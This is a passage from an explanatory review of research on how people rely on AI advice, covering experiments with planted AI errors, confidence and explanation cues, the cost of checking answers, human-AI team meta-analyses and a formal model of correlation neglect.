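The researchers told participants that the system had been 96% accurate in validation. For the last ten recordings, the researchers paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something had broken.

With the system's advice, participants got 81% right in the first block and 58% in the last. In the first block, they would have done better by accepting every recommendation. In the other three, they did worse than unaided physicians, judging by the 24 participants who classified each recording before seeing the advice. The unaided accuracy of those 24 did not change significantly across the experiment. Within about 40 recordings, participants therefore relied too little on the system when it was good and too much when it was bad.

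In the third block, half of the recordings that the system labeled abnormal were abnormal, and so were half of those it labeled normal. Its recommendations therefore carried no information, and a physician who knew this would have ignored them all.

Most participants did not know that the system had become less reliable. After the experiment, 6 of the 48 mentioned the decline, and 18 did so when the researchers asked directly about changes. Average trust fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale.

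A rough calculation suggests why the decline was hard to see. Participants had no answer key, so they had to infer the system's quality mainly from how often they disagreed with it. If a physician working alone is right on 80% of recordings, and her mistakes are unrelated to the system's, she will disagree with it on 26 recordings in 100 when it is right 90% of the time and on 44 when it is right 60% of the time. In a block of ten recordings, that is a change from two or three disagreements to four or five.

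She must also work out whether she or the system is wrong. If she believes the 96% figure, there is about an 86% chance that a single disagreement is her own mistake. Doubting herself is sensible at first, and participants did roughly that. Those who gave an answer before seeing the advice became less confident in that first answer as the experiment went on, although it was no less accurate. Confidence also fell sooner than trust in the system. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the 96% figure led physicians to question their own judgement instead of the AI's, but they call this finding exploratory.

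The evidence was much stronger by the last block. The imaginary physician would now disagree with the system on eight recordings in ten, when she should expect about two disagreements with a system that is 96% accurate. The real participants still gave the system's wrong answer on 42% of recordings, though they would probably have made some of those errors without advice.

The experiment also tested *cognitive forcing*, which means designing a task so that people have to think before they accept advice. Zana Buçinca and colleagues had reported in 2021 that such techniques can reduce over-reliance. In this experiment, half of the participants had to commit to a classification before they saw the recommendation, and could then revise their answer. This didn't improve their accuracy overall. In the last block they got 52% right, compared with 65% for participants who saw the recommendation first.

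That gap is weak evidence that forcing does harm, because each group had only 24 people, scores varied widely, and the gap is less than twice its standard error. But the benefit the researchers predicted did not appear. A physician who gives a first answer can see that there is a disagreement but can't tell from that who is right.

Real malfunctions may be subtler or may come and go, and physicians in a clinic could also examine the patient. Every participant completed the four blocks in the same order, and the mismatched pictures appeared at the same time as the drop to 0%, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two caused the results in the last block.

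### Questions chosen so that the system fails

In another group of experiments, researchers use language models and select or plant the models' mistakes. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

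In the first experiment, 238 people could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o and 121 people worked without one. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer on others, with a short explanation either way. Participants with access opened the chatbot on about half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its answer 93% of the time if it was right and 80% if it was wrong.

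People without the chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles. People with it solved 71% of the puzzles where it was set to be right and 32% of those where it was set to be wrong. Average confidence was 77% with the chatbot and 65% without it, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

Shaw and Nave call this pattern *cognitive surrender*, meaning the adoption of an AI system's output with minimal scrutiny. It is close to deference, although the accuracy figures alone can't show how much scrutiny people applied. Unlike in the older study of complacency, attitudes predicted behaviour. People who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, while people who scored higher on a short reasoning test were less likely to.

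Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, added the option of giving no answer. In five experiments with 3,132 people, participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, and the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got almost all of them wrong. When participants weren't paid for accuracy, those without AI answered correctly 27.5% of the time, and those with AI 9.2% of the time. One experiment also measured confidence, and the average rose from about 30 to 76 out of 100 when participants had AI.

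In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost if they declined to answer. The table shows the results of the third study, in which a reminder of the payment rule accompanied every question. The "wrong" column is 100% minus the other two.

| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 28% | 40% | 32% |
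| AI available, no money at stake | 11% | 87% | 2% |
| No AI, money at stake | 27% | 32% | 41% |
| AI available, money at stake | 16% | 76% | 8% |

Most of the increase in wrong answers came from people who would otherwise have said they didn't know, and the rest came from people who would have been right. Under the payment rule, participants without AI would lose about 3 cents on average over the six questions, and participants with AI would lose about 36 cents.

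Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that money would make people more willing to withhold an answer, and that AI would weaken this effect. None of the three experiments supported the second prediction. With AI available, money raised the share of withheld answers by a few percentage points at most. Access to AI lowered that share steeply whether or not money was at stake, and the drop was just as steep in the last experiment, where the advice appeared automatically.

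Choosing questions that the model gets wrong lets researchers distinguish people who judge the advice from people who only comply with it. In these experiments, most people did not recognise confident wrong answers.

Marcoccia and colleagues also argue that people who were unwilling to say "I don't know" can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong. This seems too strong. Participants did not know that the researchers had picked questions the model would fail. Someone who expects to get a quarter of the questions right alone, and who has found chatbots good at film trivia, may reasonably follow the advice and still be wrong. The researchers also tried GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three failed the hardest question but were often right on the others, so people who relied on the advice in the same way would have done better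 with a stronger model.

Selected errors also can't show whether access to AI makes people more or less accurate in ordinary use, because that depends on how often the system errs. Shaw and Nave's figures allow a rough estimate. If the chatbot is right on a share *q* of puzzles, people with access to it should solve

71*q* + 31.5(1 − *q*) per cent

of them. This exceeds the 45.8% that people solved alone whenever *q* is above about 36%. If the chatbot were right on 90% of puzzles, people with access would solve about 67%. They would gain a lot from it, but they would still do much worse than someone who consulted it every time and copied its answers.

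The calculation assumes that people would behave the same way whatever the share of errors. That is unlikely to be exactly true, since they might learn to use a better chatbot more. Still, it shows that the same behaviour can count as over-reliance or under-reliance depending on the accuracy the experimenter chose. It also shows that Wickens and Dixon's 70% can't be a general threshold, because these puzzles are so hard for people that even a chatbot that is wrong more often than right would help them on average.

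### Why some people follow too much and others too little

Studies disagree partly because they test different systems. Researchers who test a very accurate system will mostly find people failing to follow its correct advice, while those who plant errors will mostly find people following the errors. An estimate based on ChatBench, a collection of conversations in which people answer test questions with a language model's help, suggests that under-reliance still occurs with language models.

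The effect of feedback depends on how people receive it. Dietvorst's participants saw true results before making a single choice about the model, and many rejected a good one. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, with 450 people, feedback after each puzzle seemed to help. Some participants were told immediately whether each answer was right and earned $0.20 and a lottery entry for each right one. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42% of the time, compared with 20% in the control group, and followed its right answers 92% of the time, compared with 88%. Since both rates improved, these participants had become better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious.

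The experiment combined money with feedback, so it's unclear which of them mattered. Marcoccia and colleagues offered money without any mention of feedback, and accuracy with AI rose by only five to seven percentage points. The comparison is loose because the tasks differ, and that difference may matter more. Money and feedback raised accuracy on Shaw and Nave's puzzles from 42% to 64% even when people had no chatbot, because people can work out the answers if they make an effort. Effort doesn't help with a question like the colour of a turtle in a film the person hasn't seen, and in two of Marcoccia and colleagues' three experiments with money, the money made no difference to the accuracy of people without AI.

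Higher stakes may therefore help most on tasks where people can check the AI's answers, since on other tasks they can mainly make people more cautious. In the third film study, participants with money at stake consulted the AI on 4.5 of the six questions on average, compared with 5.3 without it, and withheld slightly more answers.

Time also affects whether people can check answers. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, with 485 people, a 30-second limit per puzzle reduced accuracy without the chatbot from 47% to 33%. The limit did not clearly change how selectively people followed the chatbot's right answers over its wrong ones.

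Expertise only partly protects people from wrong AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers fell from 82% to 46%. In *Investigating physician trust in AI systems*, researchers who ran an earlier experiment also report that physicians could not effectively filter out inaccurate advice. Like the heart-sound study, the Dratsch experiment used a simulated system with planted errors, so its figures measure how readers respond to bad advice, not how often a real system would mislead them.

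Reliance may also depend on whether people see the advice before forming their own view. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, reports that both lay people and physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's recommendation first. Explanations from a language model had a particularly strong effect on physicians in that order. The heart-sound study found no improvement in accuracy from reversing the order.

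The two findings concern different outcomes. Asking people to decide before they see the system's answer may make them defer less without making them better at choosing when to defer. If the system is good, deferring less may even lower their accuracy. Deferring less to a bad system could raise their accuracy, depending on how many of their own answers were right and whether they keep those answers when the system disagrees.

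The claims officer also sees a biased sample of the system's errors, because nearly all those she hears about are refusals that householders have appealed. If she reacts to visible errors as Dietvorst's participants did, she may come to distrust the system's refusals even when they are usually right, and keep accepting its payments however often they are wrong. To correct this, the insurer would have to audit a random sample of both refusals and payments and tell her the results.

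## How do people judge an answer they cannot check?

When people can't check an answer, they judge it by features they can see, such as how sure the system sounds or whether it cites a source. These features, called *cues*, help only if they differ between right and wrong answers and people respond to that difference. The claims officer may find a confident, detailed recommendation more convincing than a short, hesitant one. Experiments suggest that much of what convinces her has little to do with whether a recommendation is right.

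### Confidence, hedging and length

A language model's internal probabilities can separate its right answers from its wrong ones much better than people reading the answers do. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured the difference in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. For multiple-choice questions, they recorded the probability that the model assigned to its chosen option. For short-answer questions, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and recorded the probability it assigned to "true". Participants saw only the question and the model's answer with an explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

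The researchers then paired right answers with wrong ones and calculated how often the right answer had the higher confidence. Chance would give 50%. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer in 75% to 78% of pairs, depending on the model, while participants' estimates were higher for it in only about 60%.

Participants also overestimated how often the models were right on the multiple-choice questions. The choice of questions may partly explain this. The researchers chose questions that covered every level of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right, and someone used to a higher success rate could reasonably guess too high. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini, which are now old.

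In a second experiment, the researchers had the models begin their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Participants saw each wording about equally often for a given question, whatever the model's internal confidence, so the wording did not indicate whether the answer was right. Participants' confidence still rose with each step from "not sure" to "sure".

Hedging would be a useful cue if it matched the model's internal confidence. Steyvers and colleagues gauged the benefit by keeping only the responses whose wording matched that confidence. For these responses, participants estimated the models' accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But they did not answer more of the multiple-choice questions correctly themselves.

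This may be because an answer the model is unsure of can still be the best guess available. If a model gives option A a 40% chance and each of the other three options 20%, a reader who knows nothing about the subject should still choose A, even after an honest "I am not sure". Participants who rejected the model's answer were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Hedging would be more useful to the claims officer, who can ask a colleague or request another photograph.

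Longer explanations also made people more confident in the answers. Participants' confidence was highest with long explanations, typically of 64 to 115 words, lower with short ones, and lower still with only an answer and a statement of confidence. The extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They ranked 54% of pairs of right and wrong answers correctly with long explanations and 57% with no explanation.

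Training may make this worse. Developers often train language models on human ratings of their answers, and Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) note in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that people tend to prefer longer and more detailed explanations. A model can therefore learn to write at length. Fluent prose is also no evidence of a good answer. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that language models state invented facts in the same fluent and often confident language as true ones.

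### Explanations, sources and contradictions

An explanation gives the reader more to evaluate than tone does, but it may not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, using three datasets and an AI system about as accurate as the participants. People working with the system did better than either did alone, but explanations did not add to the improvement. They made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was right.

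The equal accuracy matters because earlier studies had found that explanations improved decisions, but only where the system alone outperformed both the people and the combined team. There, people can score higher just by accepting more recommendations.

Kim and colleagues separated the effect of explanations from that of sources. They asked 308 people eight difficult questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. An invented language model called Theta supplied an answer, which was wrong half the time. Answers came with a paragraph of supporting detail, three clickable links, both, or neither. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta. The last column averages their accuracy across Theta's right and wrong answers.

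| With Theta's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Participants right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

In the first row, people agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones. The researchers had deliberately picked questions that most people got wrong in a pilot study, so the wrong answers were often the more plausible ones.

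Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, as a good cue should. But the advantage of sources depends on how often the system fails. If people behaved the same way with a system that was right 90% of the time, they would get about 69% right with sources alone, 72% with explanations alone and 74% with both, compared with 90% if they copied every answer.

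Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked a source link, and only 45 clicked in all four tasks that offered one. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked got 37% right, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't click. Clicking was also associated with more time per question, about 2.1 minutes compared with 1.1. These comparisons don't prove that clicking helped, because careful people may be both more likely to click and more likely to be right.

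When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding links also raised participants' average confidence in their final answer from 4.9 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale. The links in this experiment led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages. Language models don't always provide such links, and a false citation could raise confidence just as much for a reader who never opens it.

Contradictions were the most informative cue in the experiment. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and none of those for right answers did. One of the three answered yes to the question about Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which puts Brazil's share just under half. People agreed with the self-contradictory wrong answers 70% of the time and with the consistent wrong answers 83% of the time.

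The contradictions arose naturally in only three questions, so the wrong answers to those questions may have been easier to spot for other reasons. People still accepted most of the contradictory answers, even though they needed only easy arithmetic to reject the one about Brazil.

### What it costs to check

Explanations can reduce over-reliance under some conditions. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people decide how much to engage with a recommendation by weighing effort against benefit, though not always consciously. Accepting a recommendation takes almost no effort, but the person also accepts any mistakes in it. Doing the task alone or checking the recommendation takes more effort but can avoid some of those mistakes. People choose whichever option seems most worthwhile, so an explanation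 should reduce over-reliance only if it makes checking easy enough to change that choice.

A simplified version of the argument is that checking is worthwhile when

*p* × *d* × *B* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the recommendation is wrong, *d* is the chance that a check will find and correct the mistake, *B* is the benefit of correcting it, and *c* is the cost of the check. Suppose the officer thinks 10% of recommendations are wrong, a check would correct 80% of those, and correcting one is worth 20 minutes of her time. A check is then worth 0.1 × 0.8 × 20 = 1.6 minutes. If she has to read the whole file, which takes five minutes, she will accept the recommendation unread. If the system highlights the decisive clause and she can check it in one minute, she will check. An explanation that takes five minutes to follow would change nothing.

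Vasconcelos and colleagues think this explains many earlier failures. In Bansal's reading-comprehension task, for example, following the AI system's explanation took about as much effort as reading the passage.

The researchers tested the account with mazes. Participants had to pick the true exit from four options, using suggestions from a simulated AI system that was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw the system's path highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall. The highlighted path made no clear difference to over-reliance in small and medium mazes, although the researchers had expected it to help in medium ones. In the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, it reduced over-reliance and seemed to improve accuracy.

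Other experiments varied how much effort checking took. When the researchers described the path in words ("left, up, right, up"), participants over-relied more than with the highlighted path, and about as much as with no explanation. When the researchers coloured the path blue after it crossed a wall, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, though only 15 people saw this version. In an experiment with 114 people, participants also over-relied less when a right answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent.

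These results support the cost-benefit account, but the mazes are an unusually favourable test because the explanation shows every error as a line through a wall, which anyone can see is wrong. If a claims system writes that the staining "suggests a slow leak", the officer can detect a mistake only if she knows what a slow leak looks like. The self-contradictory answer about Brazil is closer to the maze, since a reader could find the error in the answer itself.

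In some jobs, checking an answer properly takes as much work as the original task. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes workshops where people oversaw an AI system that graded students' tests. Most began by grading the tests themselves and comparing their marks with the system's, and one complained that "you still had to read everything". Some looked for a quicker method, such as examining only tests with zero or full marks, where they expected the system to make more mistakes. This relies on another cue, and it saves time only if they are right about where the mistakes are.

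### What users know, and what they think they know

Knowledge makes checking easier. An experienced officer may recognise at a glance that the stain in a photograph came from a burst pipe, while a new colleague would have to look it up. Experts can still err when a suggestion influences what they see, as even the most experienced radiologists did in the mammogram experiment.

People also have to judge their own ability, and those who overrate it may reject good advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) studied the *Dunning–Kruger effect*, the tendency of less competent people to overestimate their performance, in 249 people who answered logical reasoning questions with help from an AI system. Participants who overestimated their performance tended to rely on the system too little. An unskilled person can do this or, as is more commonly feared, accept whatever she is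 told, depending on whether she realises that she is unskilled.

Without feedback, people may also judge a system by how often it agrees with them. Zhuoran Lu and Ming Yin reported in 2021 that people relied on a model more when it agreed with them on cases where they felt confident. This test is sensible when their confidence is justified, but it favors systems that share their mistakes when they are confidently wrong.

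### The label "AI"

People can also judge an answer by who they are told it came from, and researchers can change the named source while keeping the advice identical. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) did this with 1,339 teachers in Greece in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* Each teacher reviewed one student exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. The researchers told some teachers that the mark came from a colleague and others that it came from an AI grading system.

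The suggested mark was always wrong. In the harsh version, the student had four of five answers right and deserved 8, while in the lenient version the student had one right and deserved 2. The teachers saw a list showing which answers were correct, so they could easily work out the fair mark. They then entered their own mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one.

When the suggested mark was harsh, teachers gave marks that were an average of 1.38 points from the fair mark if they believed a colleague had made the suggestion, and 1.58 points if they believed an AI system had. After adjusting for factors such as the teachers' subjects and counties, the estimated effect of the AI label was about 0.3 points (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 0.5), or 22% of the 1.38-point average. When the suggested mark was lenient, the averages were 1.93 points with the human label and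 1.81 with the AI label, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Teachers therefore corrected an unfairly low mark less when they thought it came from AI. The effect was modest, since even the AI group removed nearly half of the three-point error on average. Both groups also left a large part of the error uncorrected, although the list made checking almost effortless. The cost-benefit account may still explain this, because teachers also had little to gain from checking. The exercise was hypothetical, and each completed survey earned a €0.50 donation to charity, apparently regardless of the mark.

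It is unclear why the label mattered only for harsh marks. Goulas and colleagues suggest that a harsh AI grader seems competent, so teachers defer to it. Their statistical analysis, which they call suggestive evidence, attributes about 73% of the effect to perceived ability. But teachers rated the AI grader's ability below the human's in both versions, though by less when the mark was harsh. It is therefore hard to see how higher perceived ability could have caused the deference. Teachers also gave these ratings after choosing their own marks, and may have adjusted the ratings to fit.

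The effect was clear among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or considered themselves good with technology. It was small and not statistically significant among their counterparts. The estimates for some of these groups overlap, so the experiment doesn't establish that younger or technically confident teachers defer more than others. Still, the results give employers reason to doubt that familiarity with technology makes someone a good overseer.

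### Changing how people use advice

Cognitive forcing can mean asking users for their own answer first or making them wait for an explanation. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, *To Trust or to Think* (2021), cognitive forcing significantly reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing explanations. Participants tended to perform best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so an employer who chose a system based on users' preferences might choose one they perform worse with.

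Part of the reduction seems to come from a general reluctance to accept advice. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, forcing in Buçinca's experiment also made people follow correct recommendations less often. Forcing means advice takes more effort to accept, but it doesn't necessarily make the advice easier to check, which may be why it did not improve accuracy in the heart-sound study.

Forcing helped most among people with a high *need for cognition*, a personality trait that reflects how much someone enjoys effortful thinking, though these people may have needed the least help. Vasconcelos and colleagues looked for a similar pattern with explanations in their hardest mazes but did not find it, perhaps because those mazes were so difficult that even people who like thinking relied on the system.

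Displays of uncertainty change the cues people use to judge an answer, without changing how they go about judging it. *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim, Vera Liao and others, tested hedged answers with 404 people answering medical questions. Hedging in the first person, as in the title, made participants agree with the system less and answer more accurately. Impersonal hedging ("It's not clear, but...") had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

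The gain in accuracy contrasts with the result of Steyvers and colleagues. The number of possible answers may explain some of the difference. A reader who doubts one answer to a yes/no question has a reason to choose the other, but a reader who doubts one of four options still has to pick among the remaining three. The claims officer's choice between paying and refusing is more like the yes/no question. Hedging could therefore improve her decisions if the system hedges mainly when it is likely to be wrong.

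Feedback gives people direct evidence of quality, so they depend less on cues. Feedback seemed to help with Shaw and Nave's puzzles, but someone has to know the right answer soon after the decision, and an insurer usually doesn't.

The same training, given before the work starts, may affect people differently. A tutorial tested by He and colleagues showed participants that the AI system's advice could be wrong. It improved self-assessment and reliance among people who had overrated themselves, but it may have made reliance less appropriate among those who had underrated themselves. An insurer that gave every officer the same course could therefore help its overconfident staff but harm those who underrate themselves, so it would do better to first test how well officers judge their own work.

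## When does a better-informed system improve the joint decision?

A better-informed system improves a person's decisions when it supplies evidence she lacks and she gives that evidence roughly the right weight. In experiments, people with AI advice usually decide better than people without it. On average, though, they decide worse than the person or the system alone, whichever is better.

### How teams compare with their better member

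*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons from experiments that tested people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, the human-AI teams did worse than whichever member did better alone, with a *Hedges' g* of −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. If the scores in an experiment had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the team would be about 2.3 points behind its better member. The teams did better than people alone, with a Hedges' g of 0.64.

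When people alone outperformed the AI system, the team tended to do better than either, but when the system was better, the team tended to do worse than the system alone. This makes sense if the person makes the final decision, because her overrides are more likely to be mistakes when the system is the better judge.

The comparison is demanding because an organisation may not know in advance which of the two is better. Using the higher of two measured scores also makes the benchmark slightly too high, because which score is higher depends partly on chance.

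Most of the systems in that analysis were not generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated it for generative AI with almost entirely new studies, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the results. Across 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. Only 171 of the comparisons included the AI working alone, and in those the team did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52).

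People gained most from AI when the AI alone was stronger than they were. A strong system can therefore help people a great deal and still do better alone. Teams also did better when the person and the AI divided the work, for example by handling different sub-tasks. These are associations across very different experiments, so they don't show that dividing the work caused the improvement. The researchers also checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated process.

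Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that such averages are too pessimistic because most experiments give people no chance to learn. They re-examined the 74 studies behind the 2024 result, which typically had one session of about 30 tasks, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten studies gave such feedback in at least some conditions. On average, the team was 0.12 ahead of its better member with feedback and 0.17 behind without it, but neither estimate was clearly different from zero.

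The contrast was sharper when the system also explained its answers. Teams with explanations and feedback were ahead by 0.30, while those with explanations alone were behind by 0.31. An explanation may be more useful once people have seen which kinds of explanation accompany mistakes. But the 0.30 figure comes from only 24 comparisons, and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the 74 studies varied feedback within an experiment, so the studies that gave feedback may have differed from the others in other ways. The claims officer, who gets little feedback, would be closer to the group without it.

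### More accurate systems and worse teams

Gagan Bansal and colleagues showed in 2019 that an update can make a system more accurate while making the combined decisions of the system and its users less accurate. Users learn where a system tends to fail, and an update can move its errors to cases they no longer check.

Suppose 60 of the officer's 100 claims concern burst pipes and 40 concern thefts. The old system is right on all 60 burst pipes but on only 28 thefts. She has noticed this, so she accepts its recommendations on pipes and decides the thefts herself, getting 34 right. Together they get 94 right. The new version is right on 55 burst pipes and 37 thefts, which raises its own score from 88 to 92. If she still divides the claims the same way, the team gets 55 + 34 = 89.

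Even if she learns to follow the new version on thefts too, the team will get only 92, unless she can spot some of the new errors on pipes. Bansal and colleagues proposed penalising a new version during training for mistakes that the old one did not make. This can make the new version somewhat less accurate, but what users have learned about the system stays useful.

A 2023 experiment by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues showed that people can also fail to use good information when the system stays the same. The researchers varied whether professional radiologists saw an AI system's predictions and whether they saw contextual information about the patient. The contextual information improved diagnoses, but the AI predictions did not do so consistently and sometimes made diagnoses worse.

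Agarwal and colleagues traced this to two errors. The radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own, and they ignored that the two were related. These errors partly offset each other, because the first reduces the AI's influence and the second increases it. Correcting only one could therefore make decisions worse.

### Counting the same evidence twice

*Correlation neglect* means treating related pieces of evidence as if they were independent. Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann demonstrated it in experiments on how people form beliefs. It can easily happen when a person and an AI system have looked at the same file.

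Suppose the officer starts out undecided about a claim. The photographs favour a slow leak by 3 to 1, and a plumber's note favours a burst pipe by 4 to 1. Together they favour a burst pipe by 4 to 3, so she should pay. The system has seen only the photographs, and it reports a slow leak with 75% confidence, which is the same 3 to 1. If she treats this report as separate evidence and multiplies the odds again, she gets 9 to 4 in favour of a slow leak and refuses a claim she should have paid, even though the photographs justified the system's confidence.

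A *Bayesian* decision-maker knows how reliable each source is and how much the sources overlap, and she combines them accordingly. On average, seeing the system's output can't make her decisions worse, because she could ignore it and uses it only when that improves her expected result. She also can't do worse on average than the system, because she could copy it. The output will still mislead her on some individual claims.

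A Bayesian decision-maker's expected gain from an AI output is the output's marginal value, meaning what it adds to her own information. Amin and colleagues prove that a real person's gain equals this marginal value minus a penalty for how far her decisions depart from the Bayesian's. The equation holds exactly for certain measures of loss, such as squared error. Advice does harm when the penalty is larger than the marginal value, which can happen even with accurate advice if it contains little new information.

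### A formula for joint accuracy

Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a model of yes/no decisions in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*. The model treats evidence as separate *cues*, such as a stain in a photograph or a line in a plumber's note. The person and the system each hold some of the cues, and the overlap, λ, is the share of the system's cues that the person also holds.

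The capabilities τH and τA measure how informative the human's and the AI's cues are in total. If both outcomes are equally likely beforehand, a party with capability τ working alone is right with probability Φ(√(τ/2)), where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. A party with a capability of 0.5 is right 69.1% of the time, and one with a capability of 2 is right 84.1% of the time.

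Two more numbers describe how the person uses the advice. Her awareness of the overlap, α, ranges from 0 (she treats the two sources as independent) to 1 (she perceives the overlap correctly). The weight she gives the system's evidence, β, is 1 if she takes it at full strength and less than 1 if she discounts it. β measures reliance, though Kong and colleagues call it "trust".

She multiplies her own evidence by wH and the system's by wA, adds the two, and chooses whichever answer the total favours. The weights are

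wH = (τH − αλτA) / (τH − α²λ²τA)

wA = β × τH(1 − αλ) / (τH − α²λ²τA)

and her accuracy with the system's help is

Φ( (wHτH + wAτA) / √(2(wH²τH + wA²τA + 2wHwAτAλ)) )

The numerator is how far the total leans towards the right answer on average, and the denominator is how much it varies from case to case. The last term under the root comes from the overlap. A misleading cue that both parties hold pushes them in the same wrong direction, so their errors don't cancel.

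If she ignores the overlap completely (α = 0), the weights reduce to wH = 1 and wA = β. In the table, the officer has τH = 2 and is right 84.1% of the time alone, and the system has 80% overlap. The table compares an officer who double-counts, giving the system full weight, with a Bayesian who has the same evidence.

| System's capability (τA) | System alone | Officer who double-counts | Bayesian officer |
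|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69.1% | 83.5% | 84.3% |
| 2.0 | 84.1% | 85.4% | 85.4% |
| 2.4 | 86.3% | 86.1% | 86.4% |

Each row falls in a different region. The double-counting officer would do better alone than with the weak system. She and the middle system do better together than either does alone. The strongest system does best without her. The Bayesian officer beats both alternatives in every row, though sometimes only slightly.

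For someone who ignores the overlap, the boundaries between the regions are as follows. The human alone is most accurate if

τA < τH × (β + 2λ − 2) / β

and the AI alone is most accurate if

τA > τH × (2β − 1 + √((2β − 1)² + 8βλ)) / (4βλ)

The team is most accurate between these limits. In the example, they are 1.2 and about 2.33, which correspond to a system that is right between 78% and 86% of the time on its own. More overlap narrows this range from both ends. Even a very weak system helps if the first limit is zero or negative, which is true at full weight when the officer already holds no more than half of the system's evidence.

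In the middle row, double-counting makes the officer overconfident but doesn't change any of her choices. The officer and the system are equally capable there, so the Bayesian also gives them equal weight.

The harm in the first row is also small, because the officer's accuracy falls by less than 0.7 percentage points, or about seven extra mistakes in 1,000 claims. At full weight, the formula never gives a loss of more than about 1.4 points compared with working alone, whatever the officer's skill or the amount of overlap. She can lose more than that only if she gives the system more than full weight. If she gave the weak system three times full weight, her accuracy would fall to 79.7%. A system that overstates its confidence could have the same effect if she takes its figures literally. Double-counting alone therefore can't explain large drops in accuracy such as those in the heart-sound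 experiment.

Giving a system too little weight can be useful. In the first row, the Bayesian officer gives the weak system's evidence a quarter of the weight she gives her own. An officer who ignores the overlap but happens to give the system's evidence a quarter of its full weight will make the same choices and also reach 84.3% accuracy. If a training course persuaded this officer to give the system's advice full weight, her accuracy would fall to 83.5%.

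Amin and colleagues' version of the model covers numerical estimates, such as the cost of a repair, and treats large errors as much worse than small ones. In this version, too much overlap can make a useful team impossible. If the officer double-counts, and the officer's own evidence is as informative as what anyone would assume before opening the file, then once overlap exceeds 75% the team never outperforms both the officer alone and the system alone, however capable the system is.

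Building a more capable system may not reduce the overlap between its evidence and the officer's. If the officer holds 40% of the available evidence and the system draws on a random sample of all of it, she will already hold about 40% of what the system uses, even as the sample grows. The insurer could reduce the overlap by giving the system new kinds of data, such as weather records, or by training it to predict what officers miss.

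### What people did on ChatBench

Kong and colleagues applied the model to ChatBench, in which 643 online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each worker had help from one of two language models, GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. The estimates use 2,199 answers from 315 workers who first answered alone and stated their confidence, then received a definite recommendation from the AI system.

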